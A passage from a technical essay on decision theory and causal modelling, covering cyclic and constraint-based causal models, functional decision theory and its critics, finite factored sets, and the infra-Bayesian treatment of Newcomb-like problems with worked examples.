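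Adding a fifth arrow from B to D removes the false implication. The graph can then represent the right probabilities, so a simulator that generates the opinions in the order C, B, D, A reproduces the table exactly. But the graph no longer shows that B and D are independent given A and C.

Undirected graphs, in turn, can't represent some patterns of independence that directed graphs can. Suppose two fair coins are flipped independently, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The directed graph has an arrow from each coin to the bell. If the bell rings, three results are equally likely, so the first coin is heads with probability 2/3. Learning that the second coin is tails raises this to 1. An undirected graph with a line from each coin to the bell wrongly implies that the coins are independent given the bell. Adding a line between the coins removes this error, but then the graph doesn't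 show that the coins are independent when we don't know whether the bell rang.

### A constraint on a common effect

The bell also shows how a constraint can correlate variables that have no causal connection. Let the predictor's bit b and the agent's bit a come from two separate fair coins, and let c be 1 when they match. Requiring c = 1 removes half the runs and leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally likely. The infallible predictor gives the same distribution, but here a and b have no arrow between them and no common cause. The termite letter in XOR blackmail and Muggsy's shortness produced correlations in the same way.

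This model gives a and b the same probabilities as the one in which a hidden bit d determines both, but the two models can be told apart by intervening. In the hidden-bit model, setting a to 1 doesn't change b. If c = 1 is a requirement that still holds when someone sets a, then b has to match a, and even CDT would recommend taking one box. If c = 1 is only a fact that the agent has learned about this run, a different a would have produced a mismatch, and c would have been 0. A modeller who adds a constraint therefore has to specify whether it still holds under an intervention.

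### Graphs with loops

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value. Without loops, we can solve the equations in order from causes to effects, and there is always exactly one solution. Feedback creates loops. In a market, for instance, the price affects how much people buy, which in turn affects the price. With loops, the equations describe where the system settles, and a solution is a fixed point.

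Such a model may have no solution, or several, as Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) show in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. Let e be the noise, and suppose one equation is x₂ = x₁. If the other is x₁ = x₂ + e², there is no solution unless e = 0. If the other is x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e², then x₂² = e², so both e and −e are solutions. The model doesn't specify which one holds, so it doesn't determine a single probability distribution.

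An intervention can also destroy a solution. Consider

x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃.

Substituting the third equation into the second gives x₂ = e₂ + e₃, and the other two values follow. But if someone sets x₃ to 1, the first two equations have a solution only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero when the noise is normally distributed. Setting x₂ to 1 as well makes the system solvable again. An agent planning with a model like this could get no prediction for one of its options, even though the model describes the system well when no one intervenes.

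We could model the twin prisoner's dilemma as a loop, with the equations a = b and b = a for the twins' acts. The loop has two fixed points, both cooperating and both defecting. Setting a to "cooperate" replaces only the first equation, so b also becomes "cooperate" and the correlation survives the intervention. But the model also wrongly implies that if a bystander forced one twin's hand onto a button, the other twin's hand would move.

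### Constraints that survive some interventions

In a structural model, an equation stops applying only when someone intervenes on the variable it determines. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) replaces this rule with causal constraints models, which list the interventions under which each constraint still holds. For example, supply still equals demand if someone fixes either of them, but not if a government fixes the price. The ideal gas law, which ties the pressure of a gas in a fixed volume to its temperature, holds under every intervention. A structural model needs two copies of that law, one solved for pressure and one for temperature. If someone sets both variables at once, neither copy applies, and the model allows combinations that violate the law. A causal constraints model has no solution for those combinations.

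Such a list supplies what the allowed pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) lack. In the following table, a bit that no longer has to match keeps its previous value.

| Interventions under which a = b still holds | Someone sets a | Someone sets b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | b stays | a stays |
| Setting a | b follows a | a stays |
| Setting b | b stays | a follows b |
| Setting either bit | b follows a | a follows b |

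The allowed pairs are the same in every row. A causal decision theorist puts Newcomb's problem in the first row.

The main example in Blom and colleagues' paper is a chemical reaction. A substance S binds to an enzyme E to form a complex C, which either falls apart again or turns into a product P and releases the enzyme. Fresh S flows in at a steady rate, and P flows out. If all the rate constants are 1, the concentrations change at these rates:

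| Concentration | Rate of change |
| --- | --- |
| S | 1 − SE + C |
| E | 2C − SE |
| C | SE − 2C |
| P | C − P |

At equilibrium every rate is zero, so C = 1, P = 1 and S × E = 2, which allows many pairs of S and E. The pair the mixture reaches depends on how much enzyme it started with, free and bound together, because the reaction never creates or destroys enzyme. If it started with 2 units, 1 unit ends up free and S settles at 2. With 3 units, 2 end up free and S settles at 1.

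Blom and colleagues prove that no structural model of these four variables can reproduce this. If someone holds three of the concentrations fixed, the fourth settles where its own rate is zero, whatever the starting amounts. Those experiments determine all four structural equations, so none of them contains the starting amount of enzyme. A causal constraints model can add the missing condition that E + C equals the original total and specify that it holds unless someone sets E or C.

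The result depends on which interventions the model has to cover. If nobody can set C, a structural model of the other three concentrations works. A step-by-step simulation of the reaction also works, since it starts from the initial amounts and follows the rates. The problem arises when a model describes the equilibrium without the path that led to it. Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model can always represent the equilibria of a system whose differential equations have unique solutions, but their general construction is close to a lookup table, because it uses a separate constraint for every combination of variables someone might set.

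### Three ways to lower a bath

In a system at equilibrium, "set this variable to that value" can be ambiguous. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) gives the example of a bath with the tap running and the drain open. Three equations describe its equilibrium: the outflow equals the inflow; the outflow is proportional to the area of the drain and to the square root of the water pressure; and the pressure is proportional to the depth. In convenient units, an inflow of 2 gives an outflow of 2, a pressure of 4 and a depth of 4. The depth can be changed to 1 in at least three ways.

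| Method | Equation it replaces | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the sides down so that the bath overflows | Outflow equals inflow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the drain and divert the inflow straight to the outflow | Outflow depends on pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seal a lid over the full bath at that height | Pressure depends on depth | 2 | 4 | 1 |

(In the first row, "outflow" is what leaves by the drain, and the rest spills over the side.) Mooij's graphs therefore have nodes for equations as well as for variables, and defining an intervention requires specifying which equation it replaces.

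The arrows follow the order in which the equations are solved. An algorithm that the economist Herbert Simon devised in 1953 finds this order by pairing each equation with a variable it can be solved for. In the undisturbed bath, the inflow determines the outflow, which determines the pressure, which determines the depth. After someone cuts the sides down, the order reverses, and the depth determines the pressure, which determines the outflow. Engineers already work like this in the modelling language Modelica, where they enter equations without a direction and the software derives one.

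An agent's act also depends on more than one mechanism, such as a program that computes a decision and a hand or motor that carries it out. Supposing a different act could mean replacing either one.

### A node for the computation

Causal decision theory replaces the step that produces the physical act. The functional decision theory (FDT) of Yudkowsky and Soares replaces the step before it. Its graph has a node F for the output of the agent's decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function, and arrows from F to everything that depends on that output. For the twin prisoner's dilemma it looks like this:

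```
        F: output of the shared procedure
              /                 \
             v                   v
      agent's act            twin's act
              \                 /
               v               v
                agent's payoff
```

The payoffs are the same as for Carlsmith's deterministic copies. CDT sets the agent's act, which cuts the arrow from F to that act and leaves the twin's act unchanged, so defecting looks $1,000 better. FDT sets F and keeps both arrows, so both twins take whichever act F is set to, and FDT compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting.

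This graph has no loop and no undirected line, so a simulator can run it from top to bottom. It has the same shape as the model in which a hidden bit d determines both the prediction and the choice, but the action input is now at the top, so the simulator receives the choice before it computes either act. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from F to the prediction, and the simulator receives the choice before it fills the boxes. The argument that simulators leave something out assumed that the choice enters at the time of the physical act.

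F doesn't need a date or a place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, even if different civilisations built them and they have no relevant common cause. If a calculator sometimes makes mistakes, the dependence is weaker but remains. With a fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem, FDT gives each option the same value as conditioning on that option does.

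FDT doesn't always agree with conditioning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so no arrow runs from F to the lesion. Setting F therefore leaves the risk of cancer unchanged, and FDT recommends smoking. Newcomb's problem has the same causal graph as problems like this one, but FDT distinguishes them with an arrow that a purely causal graph doesn't have.

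So the advice depends on which arrows leave F, and the theory takes those as given. Some cases are easy. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the one in Tokyo. But there is no general method for learning such arrows from observation and experiment, as there is for causal arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory and are unsure whether it has a satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework.

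The arrows can also represent dependencies of doubtful relevance to a decision. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who would be miserable with children and is deciding whether to have them. This person's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT, so setting F to "no children" also sets the father's choice, and the person would probably never have existed. Since they would rather be miserable than not exist, FDT tells them to have children, even though they already exist and could simply decline. The graph can represent this dependence, but whether it should count when one is deciding what to do is a separate question.

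### Supposing a different output

Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, also objects that it doesn't explain how to suppose a different value for F. A fixed function on a fixed input has one output as a matter of mathematics. If that output is "cooperate", supposing that it is "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337.

In a mathematical proof by contradiction, such a supposition leads to an absurdity, from which anything follows. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that F is "take both" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent could block the derivation by refusing to draw some of the consequences. But it would still be certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false, so the resulting numbers would violate the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks what happens to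 the function's outputs for other inputs. If supposing a different output in one problem changes the outputs in others, the agent may choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of an act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT must reason about impossible suppositions, and call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow form of this reasoning, such as working out how a predictor's forecast would change. Their formal theory avoids the problem by taking the graph as an input. F is then an ordinary variable, and the do-operator applies to it as to any other.

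This answers the objection that the calculation is undefined. Given the graph, the calculation doesn't require deriving anything from a false equation, because a change to F affects only what can be reached from F along the arrows. But whoever draws the graph must already have decided what would change if F were different, which is what the calculation was supposed to tell us. The comparison with mathematicians doesn't fully help either, because they don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true. An agent that has worked out its own output is like someone assuming the negation of a theorem they have already proved.

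Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT asks us to imagine the agent's physical act changing while its decision function stays the same, which is also impossible. Schwarz disagrees, because when we imagine someone taking one box, we ordinarily imagine that their decision procedure told them to. He suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is false of some agents but not mathematically impossible. That works well for a predictor who examined the agent, since a different agent would have led to a different forecast. It works less well for a twin who was built separately, because the twin would have been the same even if this agent had been of a different kind.

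### Inferring order from factors

FDT needs an order in which the computation comes before the prediction, which somebody has to supply. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) proposes a way to infer an order from the probabilities. Pearl's methods can do this too, but they require someone to choose the variables first, and they work poorly when some variables are functions of others. For example, if two fair coins are flipped and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent. A causal graph that shows all these independences can't have any arrows, but a graph without arrows implies that all three variables are jointly independent, which is false because any two determine the third. More generally, Garrabrant and Wache (2024) state in *Factored Space Models* that when some variables are functions of others, there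 is usually no causal graph that implies exactly the independences in the data.

Garrabrant starts from a bare set of possibilities. A variable is any way of dividing the set into groups, one for each value. A factorization is a collection of variables such that choosing one value for each picks out exactly one possibility. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1, and either blue or green. Number and colour together factorize the four possibilities. Number and an artificial property, "bleen", also factorize them. A symbol is bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, so anyone who knows its number and whether it is bleen can work out its colour.

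Given a factorization, every variable has a smallest set of factors that suffices to compute it. Garrabrant calls this set the variable's history. I will avoid that word because the set isn't a sequence of events, and "ingredients" is closer to the meaning.

One variable comes before another if all its ingredients are also ingredients of the other, and two variables are independent if they share no ingredients. If the factors are number and colour, number's only ingredient is itself, while bleen's ingredients are both factors, so number comes before bleen.

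If number and bleen were the factors, colour would be the derived variable, so the order depends on the factorization. Data can help to choose between factorizations. Suppose that three-quarters of symbols are 0 and, independently, three-quarters are blue. Then 75 per cent of 0s are bleen but only 25 per cent of 1s are, so number and bleen aren't independent and can't both be factors. Bleen and colour together determine number, so all of number's ingredients are among those of bleen and colour. Number is independent of colour, so, unless that is a coincidence, they share no ingredients. All of number's ingredients must therefore be among bleen's, which gives the order.

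In Newcomb's problem, the same argument can place the choice before the prediction, although the choice happens later. Suppose that 90 per cent of people take one box and that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about both kinds of people. Whether the prediction is correct is then independent of the choice but not of the prediction, since forecasts of one box are right 99.9 per cent of the time and forecasts of two boxes only 91.7 per cent. Because the prediction and its correctness together determine the choice, the choice comes first. If the predictor instead read people's intentions perfectly and their hands slipped one time in a hundred, the prediction would come first, because the variable with the extra source of error comes second.

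An order of this kind might also resolve an apparent loop in decision-making. An agent chooses an act because of its effects, so the effects seem to come both before and after the choice. Garrabrant replies that only the agent's model of the effects comes before the choice, and the effects themselves come after it. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an abstract version of the choice could come before the boxes are filled, and the physical act could come after. The agent's own ordering would then differ from the physical one, and neither would contain a loop.

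A more deflationary view is that the ordering belongs to the process of solving constraints, not to the situation. An agent may settle its choice before it settles what the predictor did because that order makes a consistent answer easier to reach, just as someone solving a sudoku may start in any corner. Garrabrant's ordering is less arbitrary, because it follows from the factorization rather than the order in which a solver works. The theory covers only finite sets so far, and nobody knows whether a computer could always decide if a given ordering follows from a given list of independences.

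### What would have happened under another act

Factored sets also explain why some "what if" questions have no clear answer. A green 0 isn't bleen, but it would become bleen if it were painted blue or changed to a 1, and "if it were bleen" doesn't specify which. A change of number or colour is unambiguous. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" when its value fixes the values of all its ingredients. For other variables, the question can still have an answer if every way of making the change has the same effect on everything the agent cares about. The ways of lowering the bath differ in those effects, so it matters which one we mean.

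Even when an intervention is unambiguous, its results may not determine how outcomes under different acts are linked. Suppose that 50 per cent of patients recover without a drug and 60 per cent recover with it. The share who would recover either way could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent, so among patients who recover with the drug, the share who needed it could be anything from one-sixth to five-sixths. No amount of data on who recovers under each treatment would settle that share, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Bongers and colleagues give an example of this kind from the statistician Philip Dawid. In *WorldKernel*, Rovai (2026) argues that a world model should represent such links as a range, and reports that a language model asked about them gave an impossible value for 28 per cent of 300 test models. An agent can compare the expected results of its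 options without these links, since it evaluates each act separately, but it needs them to judge whether a particular act made the difference.

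## Dependence on the act and dependence on the whole policy

A predictor can respond to what an agent does, or to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that sees tails makes no choice, but its winnings still depend on its policy, so a record of what it saw and did wouldn't explain why it got the money.

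Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who writes as Diffractor), gives the most exact account of which models can represent this kind of dependence. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first post of a 2020 series, now describes its notation as obsolete and recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which applies the theory to Newcomb-like problems.

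### Four kinds of hypothesis

In 2021 Appel sorted hypotheses, meaning candidate world models, by the two properties that the argument against simulators depends on. The first is whether a hypothesis is ordered in time (dynamic) or concerns whole histories (static). The second is whether it has an input for the agent's choice (first-person) or not (third-person). Without that input, the agent can only condition on what it chooses.

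| | Third-person | First-person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | Beliefs about whole histories of the world | For each policy, beliefs about the whole history of acts and observations |
| Dynamic | Beliefs about the starting state, and a rule from each state to the next | Beliefs about the starting state, and a rule from a state and an act to an observation and the next state |

A simulator with an action input is dynamic and first-person, and it receives one act at a time. A static first-person hypothesis receives the entire policy at once, so it can assign different observations to different policies even before the first act.

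Appel describes how to translate between neighbouring corners of this square. It is easy to turn a dynamic hypothesis into a static one by running the rule to the end, with the policy supplying the acts if there is an action input. To get from third person to first person, one conditions on the policy or the act, which requires being able to read the agent's behaviour off the state of the world. To get from first person to third person, one combines the predictions for every policy and leaves completely open which policy the agent has. Appel calls the result a view on which the agent has free will.

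Converting a static model into a dynamic one is harder than the reverse. The chain rule does it for a single probability distribution, as long as each step may depend on the entire record so far, but Appel knew of no general method for the richer beliefs that infra-Bayesianism uses. Appel again works around this by including a hidden destiny in the starting state. A first-person version then needs a rule for acts that contradict the destiny.

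### Sets of distributions and worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism began with a problem in learning theory, most of which assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy explained why this assumption fails when the world contains something that predicts the agent. An agent that could work out the prediction could do the opposite, so it can't have an exact model of its predictor.

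A hypothesis in this theory is therefore a set of probability distributions, which can specify some things precisely and leave others open. In Kosoy's example, a world produces an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis could be that every second bit is 0, with no claim about the rest. The set contains every distribution in which every second bit is 0. Averaging them into one distribution would no longer leave the remaining bits open, because the average assigns definite probabilities to them too.

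The agent evaluates a policy by its worst expected result across the set. If the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45, a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 30 cents and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 55 cents. The agent can also have a prior over several such sets and learn which of them fit its experience.

### Three grades of dependence

Appel distinguishes three grades of belief by what the hidden state has to contain.

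| Grade | Hidden state | What happens when the agent acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | A deterministic environment | The environment returns an observation, whatever the act |
| Pseudocausal | A destiny | A matching act reveals the next observation; a contradictory act counts as the best possible outcome |
| Acausal | A destiny tagged with a policy that could produce it | The agent's whole policy first narrows down the starting state, and then the destiny unfolds |

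A deterministic environment is a rule that gives an observation for every record so far and every next act, including acts the agent never performs. Beliefs are causal if a set of distributions over such environments can generate them, so the agent affects results only through the acts it performs. Different mixtures of environments can generate the same beliefs. Suppose the agent sees 0 or 1 with equal chances whatever it does. The environments could be an equal mixture of one that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1, or of one that copies the agent's act and one that reverses it. No experiment could distinguish these two mixtures, just as no trial can show which patients would have recovered without the drug.

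An agent can use "causal" hypotheses in this sense without agreeing with causal decision theory. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns what was in the opaque box only after choosing. An environment that returns a million dollars for one box and a thousand for two matches everything the agent could observe, so the problem fits into the lowest grade. If the agent can see into the box first, then under a causal hypothesis the contents can't depend on its policy. Baumeler and Wolf proved this limit for a lone free agent.

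Pseudocausal beliefs can represent more dependencies because some acts rule out some destinies. The agent can't alter a destiny, but it can act so that a bad destiny would be contradictory. In acausal beliefs, the policy is part of the hidden state, so anything in the world may depend on it, including what the agent sees first.

Appel proved that, under some technical conditions and up to a rescaling, every forward simulator with an action input yields pseudocausal beliefs, whatever its hidden states contain. If every step returns a set of probability distributions, and never the result that an act is impossible, the beliefs are causal. Representing acausal beliefs in general requires supplying the agent's complete policy before the first step and conditioning the starting state on it, as in the three-party guessing game.

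The gap between the two lower grades is easy to close. One adds an extra state, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana, sends every contradictory act there, and has the agent treat it as the best possible outcome. Every act then has a result, so the beliefs become causal, and Appel proved that every policy keeps its value. A simulator that receives acts one at a time can therefore represent any pseudocausal dependence, provided that it includes this state and the agent judges by the worst case.

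The grades differ only because hypotheses can be sets of distributions. An ordinary environment, which gives a single distribution once the policy is fixed, is always causal. Sets may also make hidden states more useful. With single distributions, a simulator with hidden states can always be replaced by one that uses only the record of acts and observations. Appel's preliminary results from 2021 suggested that this isn't true of sets.

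### Why a contradiction counts as the best outcome

Giving an impossible act the highest possible reward doesn't encourage wishful thinking in an agent that considers only the worst case, as long as some other destiny in the set is consistent with its policy. The contradictory destiny then has no effect on the worst case. Appel also shows that the rule follows from the mathematics. The worst case is the minimum of a set of expected values, and ruling out every distribution leaves that set empty. By convention, the minimum of an empty set of numbers is infinite, or 1 if utilities run from 0 to 1.

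An example shows what goes wrong with the opposite rule. Suppose an act has a utility of 0.5, and one distribution in the set gives it a probability of 0.2 while another gives it 0.8. To evaluate the act, the agent keeps the part of each distribution in which it performs the act and assigns a fixed utility to the rest. If the rest counts as 0, the values are 0.1 and 0.4, so the agent relies on the distribution in which the act is unlikely. If the rest counts as 1, the values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the agent relies on the distribution in which it probably performs the act, which is where it should look for information about the act's consequences.

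The rule also changes the cosmic ray problem, in which conditioning on an improbable act made a good option look bad. In Appel's version, going left has a utility of 0.4 and going right 0.5. A cosmic ray rarely reverses the agent's decision, but when it does, the utility is 0. The table gives the agent's values under three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One distribution: the agent decides on left, and a ray sends it right with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
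| Two distributions: the same one, and its mirror image in which the agent decides on right | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |
| Two distributions: the agent goes left safely, or goes right and a ray always strikes | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent goes right for a bad reason: its model implies that it almost certainly won't, and an action that contradicts the model gets a nearly perfect value. Appel points out that an agent reasoning like this might launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't. The other rows avoid this by leaving the agent's choice open and giving each option its own distribution, in which the agent probably takes that option. The values then reflect what the options lead to. Going right is best if rays are rare accidents and worst if going right attracts them.

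An agent of this type therefore shouldn't have one confident forecast of its own policy. If a hypothesis implies that the agent will always see a correct forecast of its next act, doing the opposite of the forecast contradicts every destiny in the set and has the highest possible value. The agent does the opposite, and the hypothesis turns out to be false. This seems right, because no forecaster could announce a correct forecast to such an agent.

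### Three problems with a hidden prediction

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies this machinery to problems with a perfect predictor. In Gelb's models, the hidden state contains the policy that the predictor expects and the observations so far. The expected policy is completely open at the start. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the problem's own probabilities determine what happens, and an act that departs from the prediction is a contradiction.

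Gelb works with losses between 0 and 1, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0 and the worst case is the highest expected loss. For one round, the worst-case loss of a policy π is

W(π) = max over predictions p of Σₕ P(h | p) × loss(h),

where the sum includes only histories h in which every act agrees with π. We can imagine an opponent who picks the prediction p so as to hurt the agent. The opponent may pick a wrong prediction, but any part of the probability in which the agent exposes the mistake no longer counts.

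Newcomb's problem has two policies, taking one box and taking both. If getting the million has a loss of 0 and getting only the thousand has a loss of 1, an agent that takes one box has a loss of 0 when the prediction is correct. When the predictor expected it to take both, its act contradicts the prediction, which also counts as a loss of 0, so its worst-case loss is 0. An agent that takes both boxes has a loss of 1 when the prediction is correct, so its worst-case loss is 1. The model rules out taking both boxes and finding the million.

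XOR blackmail, the problem of the homeowner and the termite letter, shows that the method differs from conditioning. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time, while one who would refuse gets it only when there are termites. With losses of 1 for termites and 0.001 for paying, the calculation is as follows.

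| Policy | Prediction "will pay" | Prediction "will refuse" | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent refuses to pay. The chance of termites is 1 per cent under either policy, and a policy of paying adds the cost of answering letters. EDT recommends paying because it takes the letter's arrival as given. This agent compares complete policies, and whether the letter arrives depends on the policy.

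In counterfactual mugging, gaining $10,000 has a loss of 0, paying $100 has a loss of 1, and ending up with nothing has a loss of about 0.990. If the predictor is correct, an agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the predictor wrongly expects a refusal, the agent contradicts it after heads, which counts as a loss of 0, and gets nothing after tails, so the expected loss is about 0.495. Paying is better because its worst-case expected loss is 0.5, compared with about 0.990 for refusing.

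The result in this case depends on how the model treats contradictions. If the model instead allowed the prediction to be wrong, an agent that pays could hand over $100 after heads and still get nothing after tails, for an expected loss of about 0.995. That is slightly worse than refusing, so an agent that judges by the worst case would refuse.

Neither EDT nor CDT recommends paying, because when the predictor asks for the money, the coin has already landed heads and paying can only cost the agent $100. As Filan and Kosoy discuss, followers of these theories would commit in advance to paying if they could, but the theories give them no way to do so without outside help. Policy-evidential theory also has difficulty with plans that the agent would abandon after an observation.

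Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by changing how the agent updates. When the agent learns that the coin landed heads, it works out what the tails branch is worth given its policy and adds this amount to its later calculations as a constant, instead of discarding the branch. The value of paying still includes the $10,000 after tails, so the plan that looked best at the start still looks best when the request comes. Sets of distributions alone can't record such constants, so the full theory attaches a number to each member of the set. According to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory naturally leads to an implementation of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that was best before it observed anything.

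### Boxes the agent can see into

In transparent Newcomb problems, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. A policy must specify whether the agent takes one box or both in each of two cases, when the main box contains a million dollars and when it is empty, so there are four policies. The predictor's rule could depend on what the policy specifies for either case.

In the empty-box version, the predictor leaves the main box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. In the full-box version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to take only the main box on seeing it full. The table compares each policy's actual loss, with a perfect predictor, to its worst-case loss in Gelb's model. (Gelb scales the losses slightly differently in the two versions.)

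| If empty, takes | If full, takes | Empty-box version: actual | Worst case | Full-box version: actual | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| One | Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | One | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Both | Both | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The model handles the empty-box version correctly. The best policy is to refuse the sure $1,000 if the main box is empty and to take both boxes if it is full. Refusing the $1,000 looks odd, but because the agent would do so, the main box is always full and the agent leaves with $1,001,000.

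In the full-box version, the worst-case losses are wrong. Two policies win the million, but the model ranks one of them joint last and gives the other the same score as a policy that wins only a thousand. An agent with this model learns to expect an empty box and has no reason to care what it would do with a full one.

Both versions depend on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. They differ in whether a wrong prediction creates that situation. In the empty-box version, suppose the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when the main box is empty. It then leaves the box empty, and the agent can expose the mistake by taking only one box. In the full-box version, if the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when the main box is full, it also leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing it does can contradict the prediction.

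Pseudocausality fails here. For a problem of this kind, Gelb defines it as the existence of an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories all agree with π* is also optimal. In the full-box version, an agent that takes one box if that box is empty and both if it is full produces only one history, in which it finds the box empty, takes it and gets nothing. That history also agrees with the optimal policy of always taking one box. The two policies differ only when the box is full, which has probability zero under the losing policy, yet always taking one box wins a million.

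Appel's general definition covers every policy, not just the best one. It requires that an agent never do worse when the world mispredicts it than when the world predicts it correctly, with contradictions counting as the best outcome. A predictor can make mistakes under this condition, but its predictions must be open to refutation.

A static first-person hypothesis can represent the full-box version simply by listing the outcome of each of the four policies. An acausal hypothesis can also represent it, because its hidden state includes the agent's true policy. Translating acausal beliefs into pseudocausal ones deletes the policy from the hidden state, which removes the information that matters in this problem.

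### Noise, repetition and the closing theorem

A little noise can repair the full-box version. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the main box full, it still puts in the million with a small probability ε. A restrained agent takes both boxes when the main box is empty but only the main box when it is full, while a greedy agent always takes both.

In a single round, the noise isn't enough to separate the two policies. If the predictor takes the restrained agent for a greedy one, the box is empty with probability 1 − ε, and the agent's loss is about 0.999. With probability ε the box is full, the agent's restraint contradicts the prediction, and the loss is 0. The greedy agent has the same losses with the same probabilities, so both policies have an expected loss of 0.999(1 − ε).

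Repeating the game over many rounds breaks the tie between the restrained and greedy agents. If the predictor mistakes the restrained agent for a greedy one in all n rounds, the average loss is 0.999(1 − ε)ⁿ, because a single contradiction removes the whole run from the calculation. With ε = 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the probability remains after 500 rounds. The opponent could instead stop after a few wrong predictions, but these affect the average less as the number of rounds grows. The restrained agent's worst-case loss therefore approaches 0.001, its loss when it gets the million every time, while the greedy agent's stays at 0.999(1 − ε).

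Gelb's closing theorem generalizes this. It applies to problems that satisfy pseudocausality, have finitely many possible observations, and repeat forever in fixed-length rounds, resetting after each one. The agent discounts later rounds by a factor γ. As γ approaches 1, so that distant rounds count almost as much as early ones, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest actual loss in the problem. Policies that become optimal for the model in this limit also become optimal for the problem.

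The proof generalizes the argument about noise. In a pseudocausal problem, any misprediction that gives an agent with the right optimal policy a loss above the optimum must carry some chance of a contradiction. Since there are only finitely many cases, some number c below 1 bounds the fraction of the probability that remains after each such round. After m such rounds, at most cᵐ remains. If m is large, this is close to zero, and if m is small, those rounds hardly affect the long-run average.

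Appel's condition for a single run is more demanding. The probability of a contradiction must be at least x times the largest change that the misprediction makes in the probability of any event. If ordinary outcomes have utilities between 0 and x and a contradiction has utility 1, deleting the policy from the hidden state leaves the value of every policy unchanged. In the noisy full-box version with ε = 0.01, a wrong prediction can replace one history with entirely different ones, changing an event's probability by 1, but the chance of exposing it is only 0.01. So x is 0.01, and a contradiction must have a hundred times the utility of the best ordinary outcome.

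### What the method costs

Raising the value of a contradiction also makes the agent more inclined to do whatever its hypotheses imply it won't do. If a contradiction has infinite value, so does any policy to which no distribution in the set assigns probability 1, and ordinary consequences stop mattering. A value of 1 allows smoother trade-offs. Suppose one distribution gives a policy probability 1 and utility 0.8, while another gives it probability 0.3 and utility 0.1. The second contributes 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, so it lowers the agent's value for the policy only from 0.8 to 0.73, despite its forecast of 0.1.

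Judging by the worst case also makes the values the agent computes guarantees rather than estimates. This is useful when the agent faces a predictor or opponent too complex to model, but less so when it has good statistics, unless its hypotheses are narrow enough to reflect them, because the agent assumes the worst about any uncertainty that remains in the set.

The theorem concerns repeated problems, whereas philosophers usually discuss Newcomb's problem as a single decision. Gelb's results for Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging hold for any number of rounds, including one, so the restriction to repeated problems matters mainly in the noisy cases. Resetting after each round is a stronger assumption, because it rules out traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. Without resets, an agent may fall into a trap while learning which hypothesis is true.

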